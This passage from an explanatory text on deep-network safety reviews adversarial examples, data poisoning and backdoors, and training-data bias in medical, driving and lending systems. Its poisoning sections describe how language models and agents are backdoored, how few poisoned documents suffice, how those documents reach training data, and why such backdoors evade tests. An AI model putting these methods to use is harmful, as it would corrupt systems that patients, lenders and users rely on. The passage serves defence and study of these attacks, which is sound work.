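We can estimate when such a defence is worthwhile from the CIFAR-10 results in the previous section. The most robust network scored 93.6% on unaltered images and 75.3% on attacked ones, against 99.5% and roughly zero for the best ordinary network. If attackers alter a fraction *q* of the images, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only when

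0.936(1 − *q*) + 0.753*q* > 0.995(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above about 7.3%. Gilmer and colleagues give a similar threshold of 7.1% for a different pair of networks. Attackers are unlikely to alter one in 14 of a hospital's scans. But the calculation counts all errors equally, and an attacker would choose the errors that pay best.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others about the importance of ordinary errors. He thought security depends less on how many errors exist than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Adversarial perturbations can meet all these conditions.

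For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They also studied a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which imitate trusted sites to steal information. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found that attackers had used simple tricks that were decades old.

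Systems in use also have other defences. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and deep learning is most useful in the last, which few messages reach. An attacker has to get past every layer and doesn't find out immediately whether an attempt worked, so it is hard to learn from failures. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on commercial image-recognition services worked less well than research papers had suggested.

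Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of attempts, which leaves out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last. An attacker short of time might well prefer the third-placed team's method. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

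### Why attacks could become more common

The lack of known incidents is weak evidence about attacks designed to go unnoticed. If an insurer accepts a slightly altered scan, the claim looks like any other, and nobody reports an incident. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this. On whether real attackers compute gradients, they write, "We cannot prove it (yet)." *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) surveyed practitioners and tried to count incidents that never reached the media. It concluded that these were less common than ordinary security incidents, but practitioners can report only the attacks they notice.

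Attackers also choose the easiest method available at the time, and that can change. In the mole example, an insurer that blocks a cruder fraud could make subtle alterations worthwhile. Attack tools improve too. Ma and colleagues needed 27 minutes to generate a false sign, while two older, less effective methods took 47 and 63 minutes.

Waiting for the first confirmed attack could be risky in medicine, because hospitals are slow to update their software. In 2013, most American hospitals still used a disease-coding system published in 1978. But Finlayson and colleagues warn that regulators who act too early could commit hospitals to defences against the wrong threat. As a cheap precaution, they suggest storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the machine takes it. An investigator could then check whether anyone had changed the file before it reached the network. This protects the system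 without making the network itself more robust, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

The possibility of future attacks justifies precautions with few drawbacks more easily than a defence that makes the network worse on every scan. Stronger defences would be easier to justify if, for example, insurers started paying claims based on a network's output.

### Fragility without an attacker

Finlayson's two publications from March 2019 differ on whether adversarial examples are also a sign of unreliable learning. The FAQ says they are evidence that networks have not learned which changes to an image should make no difference, and gives this as a reason to doubt the networks in any safety-critical use. The journal article, published a day later, says that adversarial examples do not show networks to be "inaccurate or unreliable per se", because the perturbations would almost never occur by accident.

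The two views are compatible if the perturbations expose a weakness that also causes other errors. A network that relies on faint pixel patterns might fail when a new scanner removes them, even without an attacker. If this were the whole explanation, training a network to resist small perturbations should make it more reliable in general.

The evidence for that is poor. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which withstood small perturbations. The defence failed on every image when they altered only the background, and drawing random lines across the digit fooled it after a median of six tries, though people could still read the digits. Among robust photograph classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy are likewise no closer to human judgement, as the previous section described.

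Resistance to small perturbations is therefore a poor measure of reliability, but more direct evidence shows that networks are unreliable even without an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues cite a finding that moving one object in the background of a picture can make a network miss or mislabel other objects. Most of the phishing detector's failures came from what Apruzzese and colleagues call "natural" changes, which its developers had not foreseen.

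The third premise of the argument for safety assurance includes the claim that small changes to inputs cause errors that average accuracy does not reveal. Networks do make such errors, but the harm depends on the system and on who supplies its inputs. An insurer receives images and codes from people who profit from particular errors and can try repeatedly, so it should expect manipulation and test its whole system against both crude and subtle methods. A hospital that reads its own scans is at greater risk from a new scanner than from an attacker. For uses like this, support for the premise has to come mainly from errors that occur without anyone altering the input.

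## Data poisoning and hidden backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a network's training data so that the trained network misbehaves. This may be possible even when the attacker cannot reach the network's inputs. The attacker chooses the errors for their effect, unlike accidental errors such as a tired radiologist's wrong label. An adversarial perturbation alters one input and leaves the network unchanged, but poisoning alters the weights, so every copy of the network has the fault.

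Attackers may want to lower a network's overall accuracy, make it fail on chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, which makes the network misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger.

| Attacker's aim | Example for the X-ray network | What an ordinary test set shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | It makes more errors on all kinds of scans | A lower score |
| Failure on chosen cases | It misses one rare type of pneumonia | Little, unless the set includes many such cases |
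| Backdoor | It reports "no pneumonia" whenever a scan has a small mark in the corner | Almost nothing |

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the first backdoor in a deep network to a 2017 demonstration, in which researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training images and caused the network to misclassify signs with stickers. The review also distinguishes data poisoning, where the victim trains the network as usual on corrupted data, from model poisoning, where the attacker controls the training and hands over the finished network. An attacker who controls the training can hide a backdoor much better.

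### Why a backdoored network passes its tests

Suppose the X-ray network contains a neuron with the value

max(0, *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄ − 3.9),

where *c*₁ to *c*₄ are the brightness values of four corner pixels, from 0 to 1. The neuron outputs zero unless all four pixels are almost white. If it does fire, a large weight pushes up the "no pneumonia" score. On every other scan it adds nothing, so the network gives the same answers as a clean one and gets the same test score. A backdoor that a network learns from poisoned data is usually less tidy and involves many neurons, but it escapes tests for the same reason.

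If the trigger occurs by chance in a fraction *q* of ordinary scans, the probability that it is absent from a test set of *n* scans is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a trigger that occurs once in a million scans, a test set of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing it. Even if the test set includes one such scan, it adds only one error to the total. Keeping the test set secret from the developers does not help. If the same dishonest contractor labels both the training and test scans, the test may even count the network's wrong output as correct.

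*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned medical examples did about as well on standard medical benchmarks as versions fine-tuned on clean ones.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Language models learn mostly from text that developers collect from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how much poisoned text an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). They trained every size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.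 Each set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers judged success by the rise in perplexity, which measures how hard a text is to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 for every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

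The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect.

Earlier research assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length, and larger models would require even more, which would make them harder to poison. If about 250 documents are enough at any model size, the attacker needs no more of them for a larger model, while the developer has more text to check. A high percentage of clean data would then provide little assurance. If 99.999% of 260 billion tokens are clean, the remaining 2.6 million are still six times as many as this attack needed.

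Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. One made an existing model switch from English to German, and its success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on their share of the data. Another, which made a chat model comply with harmful requests, took about the same number of poisoned examples whether the researchers mixed them with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), a study of backdoors in language models, also describes backdoors as regularly succeeding with small absolute numbers of poisoned examples across several kinds of training.

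### Limits of the 250-document result

The figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues did not test more complicated behaviour or whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent issue an attacker's command. With 0.1% of the original text poisoned and a trigger that can occur naturally in users' requests, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, and the smallest on 13.1%. A rare string of characters worked as a trigger on only 10.5% of prompts,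 even in the largest model. The backdoor could not be detected from ordinary capability tests. Before the later training, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the clean one 58.3%.

In a single run with the rare trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts. These documents were shorter than those in the gibberish study but contained a similar amount of text in total, about 500,000 tokens. The backdoor was much weaker, perhaps because the behaviour was harder to learn, because the later clean training partly erased it, or both. An attacker may therefore need a nearly constant number of documents for one behaviour and many more for another.

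An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments on public web pages, using simulated comments so as not to harm real sites. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the developers' filters. The overall chance is

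0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

At that rate, getting 250 documents through would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation.

It is unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor was stronger in larger models after clean training. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted a preference for one company over another. After clean training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The two teams implanted different behaviours, and all their models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

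### Poisoned medical information

False medical claims in training data can do harm without a trigger. Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation from about 2,000 articles. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that harmful answers increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. The prompts were adversarial, so the increase for patients' ordinary questions may differ.

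Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Because the filter checks answers, it can help even if nobody has discovered the poison in the training data.

Attackers can also target the sources a medical system consults. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a database for entries similar to the current case and gives them to the language model along with the question. An attacker who alters the database can mislead the model without changing its weights. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on five models, including GPT-5, using five collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. Poisoning fewer than 1% of the database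 entries reduced performance by 8.78% on average.

That average includes questions for which the search returned no poisoned entry. GPT-5 was also tested on yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, scored so that 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means every answer is correct. It scored 73.2 with a clean database and 63.5 or 66.7 with a poisoned one, depending on the search method. On the questions where the search returned a poisoned entry, it scored 50.0. It scored 61.3 on the full set of questions with no database, so using poisoned references may be worse than using none.

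Yang and colleagues tried simple filters that removed unusual images, unusual text, and images that did not match their descriptions. These had little effect on how often the search returned poisoned entries. But a hospital that finds the false entries can delete them without retraining the model.

### Who could alter the data for cars and loans

Carmakers can train on recordings from their own vehicles, which outsiders cannot edit. An outsider could put stickers on real stop signs and wait for a car to record them, but would not control how the carmaker labels the images. The people best placed to poison the data are employees, labelling contractors, and suppliers of datasets or pretrained networks. Souly and colleagues make a similar point about language models, whose developers often get data for later training stages from outside contractors.

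One customer can affect only a few of the repayment records in a lender's training data, but a company that trains the lender's model has far more power. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to build its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which tiny changes will guarantee approval, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount. The bank's accuracy tests miss the backdoor because ordinary applications almost never trigger it.

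Neither Goldwasser and colleagues nor Fendley and colleagues document a real poisoning attack on a carmaker or a lender. A successful attack might go unnoticed, as with adversarial perturbations, but for driving and finance, the claim that corrupted training data cause hidden errors rests on demonstrations and hypothetical cases.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test, given standard cryptographic assumptions. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *T* that answers 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "clean", the difference

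|Pr[*T*(honest network) = 1] − Pr[*T*(backdoored network) = 1]|

is negligible. The test then does practically no better than guessing.

One method of planting a backdoor works on any classifier. It uses a digital signature, which lets a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The backdoored network's answer differs from the original network's only if the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can run the network but not look inside it has no practical way to find even one such input, because that would require forging a signature.

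Other backdoors stay hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. To plant one, the trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers used in training. The proofs that these backdoors stay hidden cover only particular kinds of model, including a simple network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, so they do not show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in every deep network.

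All these backdoors require the attacker to control the training. Goldwasser and colleagues think that an attacker who only poisons the data would probably leave detectable traces. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that if an attacker uses only the labels of poisoned examples to teach a network a secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way. Experiments on four language models were consistent with this result.

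Kaneko's proof assumes the defender has the network's weights and already has labelled examples of triggers, perhaps from investigating an attack. It therefore does not help a hospital find out whether a newly bought network contains a backdoor.

### Why searching for triggers is hard

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied how hard it is to find a trigger in the worst case. Certifying robustness means checking a statement about every input in a set, for example that no small change to a scan alters its label. Searching for a trigger adds another step:

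Is there a patch *τ* such that, for every input *x*, the network gives label *j* to *x* with *τ* pasted over it?

A 3-by-3-pixel patch with 256 brightness levels per pixel has 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹, possible versions. Checking any one of them means checking a claim about every image that could contain it.

Computer scientists rank such problems in the polynomial hierarchy by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions. Wurm proved that finding triggers is one level harder than certifying robustness, for ReLU networks and patches whose pixels take values from a fixed, finite list. Therefore, no method can settle every case with a manageable number of calls to a robustness checker unless the hierarchy collapses, meaning its higher levels are no harder than a lower one. Most theorists expect that it does not collapse, but nobody has proved this.

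Some practical tools let the patch's values vary continuously to make the search easier. Wurm gives an example where this makes a clean network look backdoored, because the tool finds a patch with values that no real trigger could have. It is an open question whether the continuous version of the problem is equally hard.

Wurm points out that neither this result nor that of Goldwasser and colleagues implies the other. Wurm's theorem concerns the hardest networks a checker could face, and the networks people actually use may be much easier to check. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that specially built backdoors defeat every efficient test, but they did not establish how hard the worst case is. Neither result shows that a product in use has a backdoor, or that ordinary backdoors are impossible to find. In the secure-code experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers detected the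 trigger, although they knew it was there.

### Provenance, filtering and retraining

Provenance checks establish where training data came from and who has changed them. A hospital with 50,000 scans can store a digital fingerprint of each one and ask a second radiologist to check a sample of the labels. Fingerprints reveal later tampering, but they do not help if the person who supplied the scans was dishonest. Label checks would miss the "clean label" attacks that Fendley and colleagues describe, in which every poisoned example has a correct label. Developers of language models cannot check billions of web pages this carefully, though they can favour trusted sources.

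A buyer of a finished network also needs to know how the supplier trained it. In principle, a supplier can prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure with properly random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The method also works best when the supplier contributes only computing power, and is much harder to apply when the buyer relies on the supplier's expertise.

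Filtering has to be almost perfect if a small number of documents is enough to poison a model. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90%, 250 remain. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested removed 94.5% of the documents with planted comments, but also 92.8% of those with natural comments, so they barely distinguished between the two. Rewriting the documents before training removed the planted gibberish, but about two-thirds of the planted false claims remained.

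Further training on clean data often weakens a backdoor without removing it. Souly and colleagues found that the English-to-German backdoor faded slowly. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), clean training reduced the success rate of a standard backdoor from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in another. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can design a signature-based backdoor to survive further training. Retraining from scratch removes a backdoor only if the developer knows which data to leave out.

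Goldwasser and colleagues also analysed a defence that does not require finding the backdoor. The user adds random noise to each input, which can disrupt a trigger if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. If those changes are large, the noise needed to disrupt them may make the network useless on ordinary inputs.

Provenance checks are probably the most useful of these defences for a hospital or lender that trains its own network, since the data are limited and come from known sources. They protect the buyer of a large language model much less, because the buyer cannot inspect its training data. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what such a model can do if a trigger activates a backdoor, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands.

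## Unintended bias and misleading cues in training data

Unintended bias is systematic error that disadvantages a group without the developers intending it. A network can learn it even when nobody has tampered with the inputs or the training data, so it concerns every hospital, carmaker and lender, including those that no attacker would target.

"Bias" has two other meanings in this field. It can mean the constant in a neuron's weighted sum, which has no connection with groups of people. In statistics, the bias of an estimate is the difference between its average and the true value. If a credit model overstates the risk of default by five percentage points for half its applicants and understates it by five points for the rest, it has no statistical bias overall, but it still errs systematically against the first half.

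### Small samples and wrong labels

Training minimises the average loss, so each group's loss is weighted by its share of the data. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled the people in four sets of street photographs and found 591 children among 20,115 pedestrians, or 2.9%. In a training set with the same share of children and equal starting losses for children and adults, halving the loss on children would reduce the average only as much as cutting the loss on adults by 1.5%.

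A shortage of examples also makes bias harder to detect. Three of the four datasets came from European cities and included so few dark-skinned people that Li and colleagues could compare skin tones only in the fourth, from the United States.

More data will not help if the label measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicts what patients' care will cost, as a stand-in for how much care they need. The researchers compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

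Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because poverty and distrust keep people from seeking care. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore understate how ill Black patients are. The tool predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked its predictions against actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

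Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same data, with race excluded, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label the model predicts | Black patients among the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
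| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the other figures moved by only a few points. Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions but corrected little of the original tool's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been enrolled at random.

Any model that predicted cost well would have the same fault, and Obermeyer and colleagues do not present the tool as a deep network. The study is therefore good evidence about labels, but not about a weakness specific to deep networks.

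### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

A network may also learn a cue that predicts the label only in the training data. Researchers have found something close to the earlier example of an X-ray network that responds to the word "portable". In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. They trained deep networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on new patients from both places and from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

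A network's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained at the NIH had an AUC of 0.750 there and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The one trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at the NIH.

A network trained on both hospitals' scans seemed far better, with an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the two combined. But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai scans alone, 0.733 on the NIH scans alone and 0.815 in Indiana. The combined score was high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia scans in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. A program that ranks every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, and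 treats scans from the same hospital as ties, has an AUC of about

(0.91 + 0.80) / 2 ≈ 0.86.

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program, which never looks at a lung.

The study tested whether networks use this cue by training them on five cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The cohorts had the same overall rate of pneumonia and differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

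| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC on new patients from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Of these five networks, the one that scored worst on the familiar hospitals scored best at the new one in Indiana. A developer who chose among them by the usual held-out test would have picked the network that scored worst there.

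Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital a scan came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of scans from the NIH and Mount Sinai. It used a metal token that technicians place beside the patient, but when the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 patches, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished scans taken in Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The two departments used scanners from different makers, and one department's images were stored with the colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Even a network built for one hospital can therefore learn to recognise the source of a scan instead of signs of disease.

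The Indiana results are uncertain because the test set had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the two networks trained at a single hospital may have performed worse there by chance. The hospitals also used different rules to label pneumonia. Neither problem explains the pattern in the five cohorts, since all five were tested on the same Indiana scans and labels.

More recent evidence also shows that performance often falls at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found that specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears, fell by up to 24%. Sensitivity, the share of ill patients it catches, stayed above 85% in most of the outside tests. In those studies, a new hospital would mainly have seen more false alarms.

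Testing at another hospital does not reveal every misleading cue. Zech and colleagues mention collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung, and it would score well wherever doctors use tubes. But it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

### Feedback from past decisions

Past decisions can determine which labels a developer sees. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. If its old rules turned away nearly everyone from one district, the data contain few repayments from there, and a new model may keep refusing people who live there. Without loans, they can't produce the repayment records that could correct the model. Obermeyer and colleagues give a similar example from policing, where algorithms predict recorded crime, which depends partly on how closely the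 police watch each group.

In medicine, labels often come from doctors' reports. If doctors tend to overlook a disease in some group, a network learns to classify those patients' scans as normal, and a test that uses labels from the same source counts the network's misses as correct. This reasoning is sound, but measuring how such errors feed back into later training data would require following a model through several rounds of decisions and retraining. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure this, because they studied one model over a fixed period.

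### Who gets a false all-clear

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether deep networks make more errors for some patient groups than for others. They trained the networks on 707,626 chest X-rays of 129,819 patients, taken from hospitals in Boston and Stanford and from the NIH. For each group, they measured the underdiagnosis rate, which is the share of patients with a disease whom the network labels "no finding".

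In the Boston data, the only data that included race and insurance, the networks missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. For example, the networks missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in White women. The groups with more missed disease also had fewer false alarms, which suggests the networks were biased towards classifying these patients as healthy rather than simply less accurate for them.

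The NIH data did not fit the pattern, with the highest rates among men and patients over 80. This may be due to chance, because the test set had only 37 "no finding" scans from patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

Part of the pattern could come from using one cut-off score for all patients. Young patients are ill less often, so a network that estimates risk well will tend to give them lower scores, and a larger share of those who are ill will fall below the cut-off. This suggests that some of the gap would remain even with perfect labels and plenty of data, though the missed cases can still cause harm.

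Newer and larger networks have similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* evaluated a model trained on both images and text. The model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points.

### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also calculated how often a "no finding" result was wrong. By this measure, the networks did better for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones, the reverse of the main result. Both calculations are correct. When a disease is more common in one group than another, some measure of error has to differ between them.

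Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that is ill. Let *m* be the miss rate and *v* the precision, which is the share of flagged people who really are ill. Among *N* people, the network catches (1 − *m*)*pN* ill patients. They are a fraction *v* of everyone it flags, so it also flags (1 − *m*)*pN*(1 − *v*)/*v* healthy people. Dividing by the number of healthy people, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

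false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*).

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017. Suppose precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.2 in both groups, but the base rates are 20% and 10%.

| Out of 1,000 people | Base rate 20% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Ill and missed | 40 | 20 |
| Healthy and flagged | 40 | 20 |
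| Healthy and cleared | 760 | 880 |
| False positive rate | 40/800 = 5% | 20/900 ≈ 2.2% |

A healthy person in the first group is more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in the second. A developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 5% to match the first group's, but the network would then flag 45 healthy people along with the 80 ill ones, and precision in that group would fall to 64%. The conflict disappears only if the network makes no errors or the groups have equal base rates.

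In the dispute over the COMPAS re-arrest score, ProPublica objected that Black defendants who were not re-arrested had received high-risk scores more often than White defendants who were not re-arrested. The company that developed COMPAS replied that about the same share of high-scoring defendants were re-arrested in both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups had different overall re-arrest rates.

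Developers therefore have to choose a measure, and for safety the sensible choice depends on which error does more harm. In cancer screening, an ill patient whose cancer is missed goes home untreated, while a false alarm usually leads to another test, so miss rates matter most. In lending, the error that harms applicants is the false alarm, where the lender refuses someone who would have repaid.

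A hospital can fairly easily equalise only the miss rate across groups by setting a different cut-off for each. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the hospital then has to know each patient's group, that race has unclear boundaries, and that each added trait multiplies the number of cut-offs until some groups are too small to set one reliably. Equalising false alarms as well may require deliberately making the network worse for some patients.

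### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

Developers can also try to correct the network during training. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the trait that defined the groups, the training method and its settings. Some methods gave more weight to under-represented groups. Others trained the network against a second one that tried to guess the patient's group from the first network's internal values, so that the first network would learn to discard this information.

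Networks trained in the ordinary way missed an enlarged heart at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between the oldest and youngest adults. Several correction methods closed this gap on new patients from Boston with little loss of overall performance. However, the accuracy of the corrected networks' stated probabilities tended to differ more between groups.

Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, including some in Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston also had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness often did not carry over. For the fairness gap between age groups in detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation between Boston and elsewhere was 0.98. For the gap between groups defined by both sex and race in detecting collapsed lungs, it was −0.50, so networks that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.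 Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and trait, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

One network trained at Stanford gave women and men a false all-clear equally often there. At a hospital in Boston, its rate of false all-clears rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men.

Networks whose internal values contained the least information about a patient's demographic group tended to stay fairest at new hospitals, more so than those with the smallest fairness gap in Boston. This is consistent with networks using demographic traits as cues whose usefulness varies from place to place. It is only an average tendency across 42 combinations of data, diagnosis and trait, so a hospital cannot rely on a supplier's fairness figures and needs to measure errors among its own patients.

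### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

Li and colleagues tested eight deep networks for pedestrian detection on their labelled photographs. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults. At night they missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults.

The average over eight detectors understates how unevenly the best ones detect adults and children. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children. Its overall miss rate was still under 6% because so few of the pedestrians were children.

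Children take up fewer pixels, and detectors miss small figures of any age more often, so a shortage of children in the training data may not be the main reason detectors miss them. If size is the problem, a sharper camera could help more than extra photographs of children. The 27% miss rate also comes from single photographs. A car sees a child in many frames, so this rate does not mean that it would fail to notice 27% of children.

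The evidence on skin tone is mixed. Li and colleagues found average miss rates of 30.15% for light-skinned people and 29.71% for dark-skinned people, and in the few cases where the difference was significant, detection was worse for light-skinned people. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites an earlier test in which two detectors were right more often about light-skinned people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites another test that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in poor light. There is much stronger evidence that detection is worse for children.

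Error rates can also differ by traits that no discrimination law mentions. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors, some of them recent, on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people with their legs together, with straight arms, or seen from the side, which usually means they are crossing the road. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate and the smallest gaps between groups, so developers did not have to give up accuracy for more even performance.

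Some researchers propose letting general-purpose language models make driving decisions, which could introduce bias even after a pedestrian has been detected. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, gave four models 3,157 written traffic scenes and changed only the description of the person about to cross. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop for 92% of pedestrians of unstated gender, 61% of women and 10% of people described as paralysed. The model may have taken "paralysed" to mean that the person would not move. GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and most of its differences between groups were not significant. None of these models was driving a car, so the results suggest a risk in a proposed design but don't show how robotaxis in service behave.

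### Lending law on discriminatory effects

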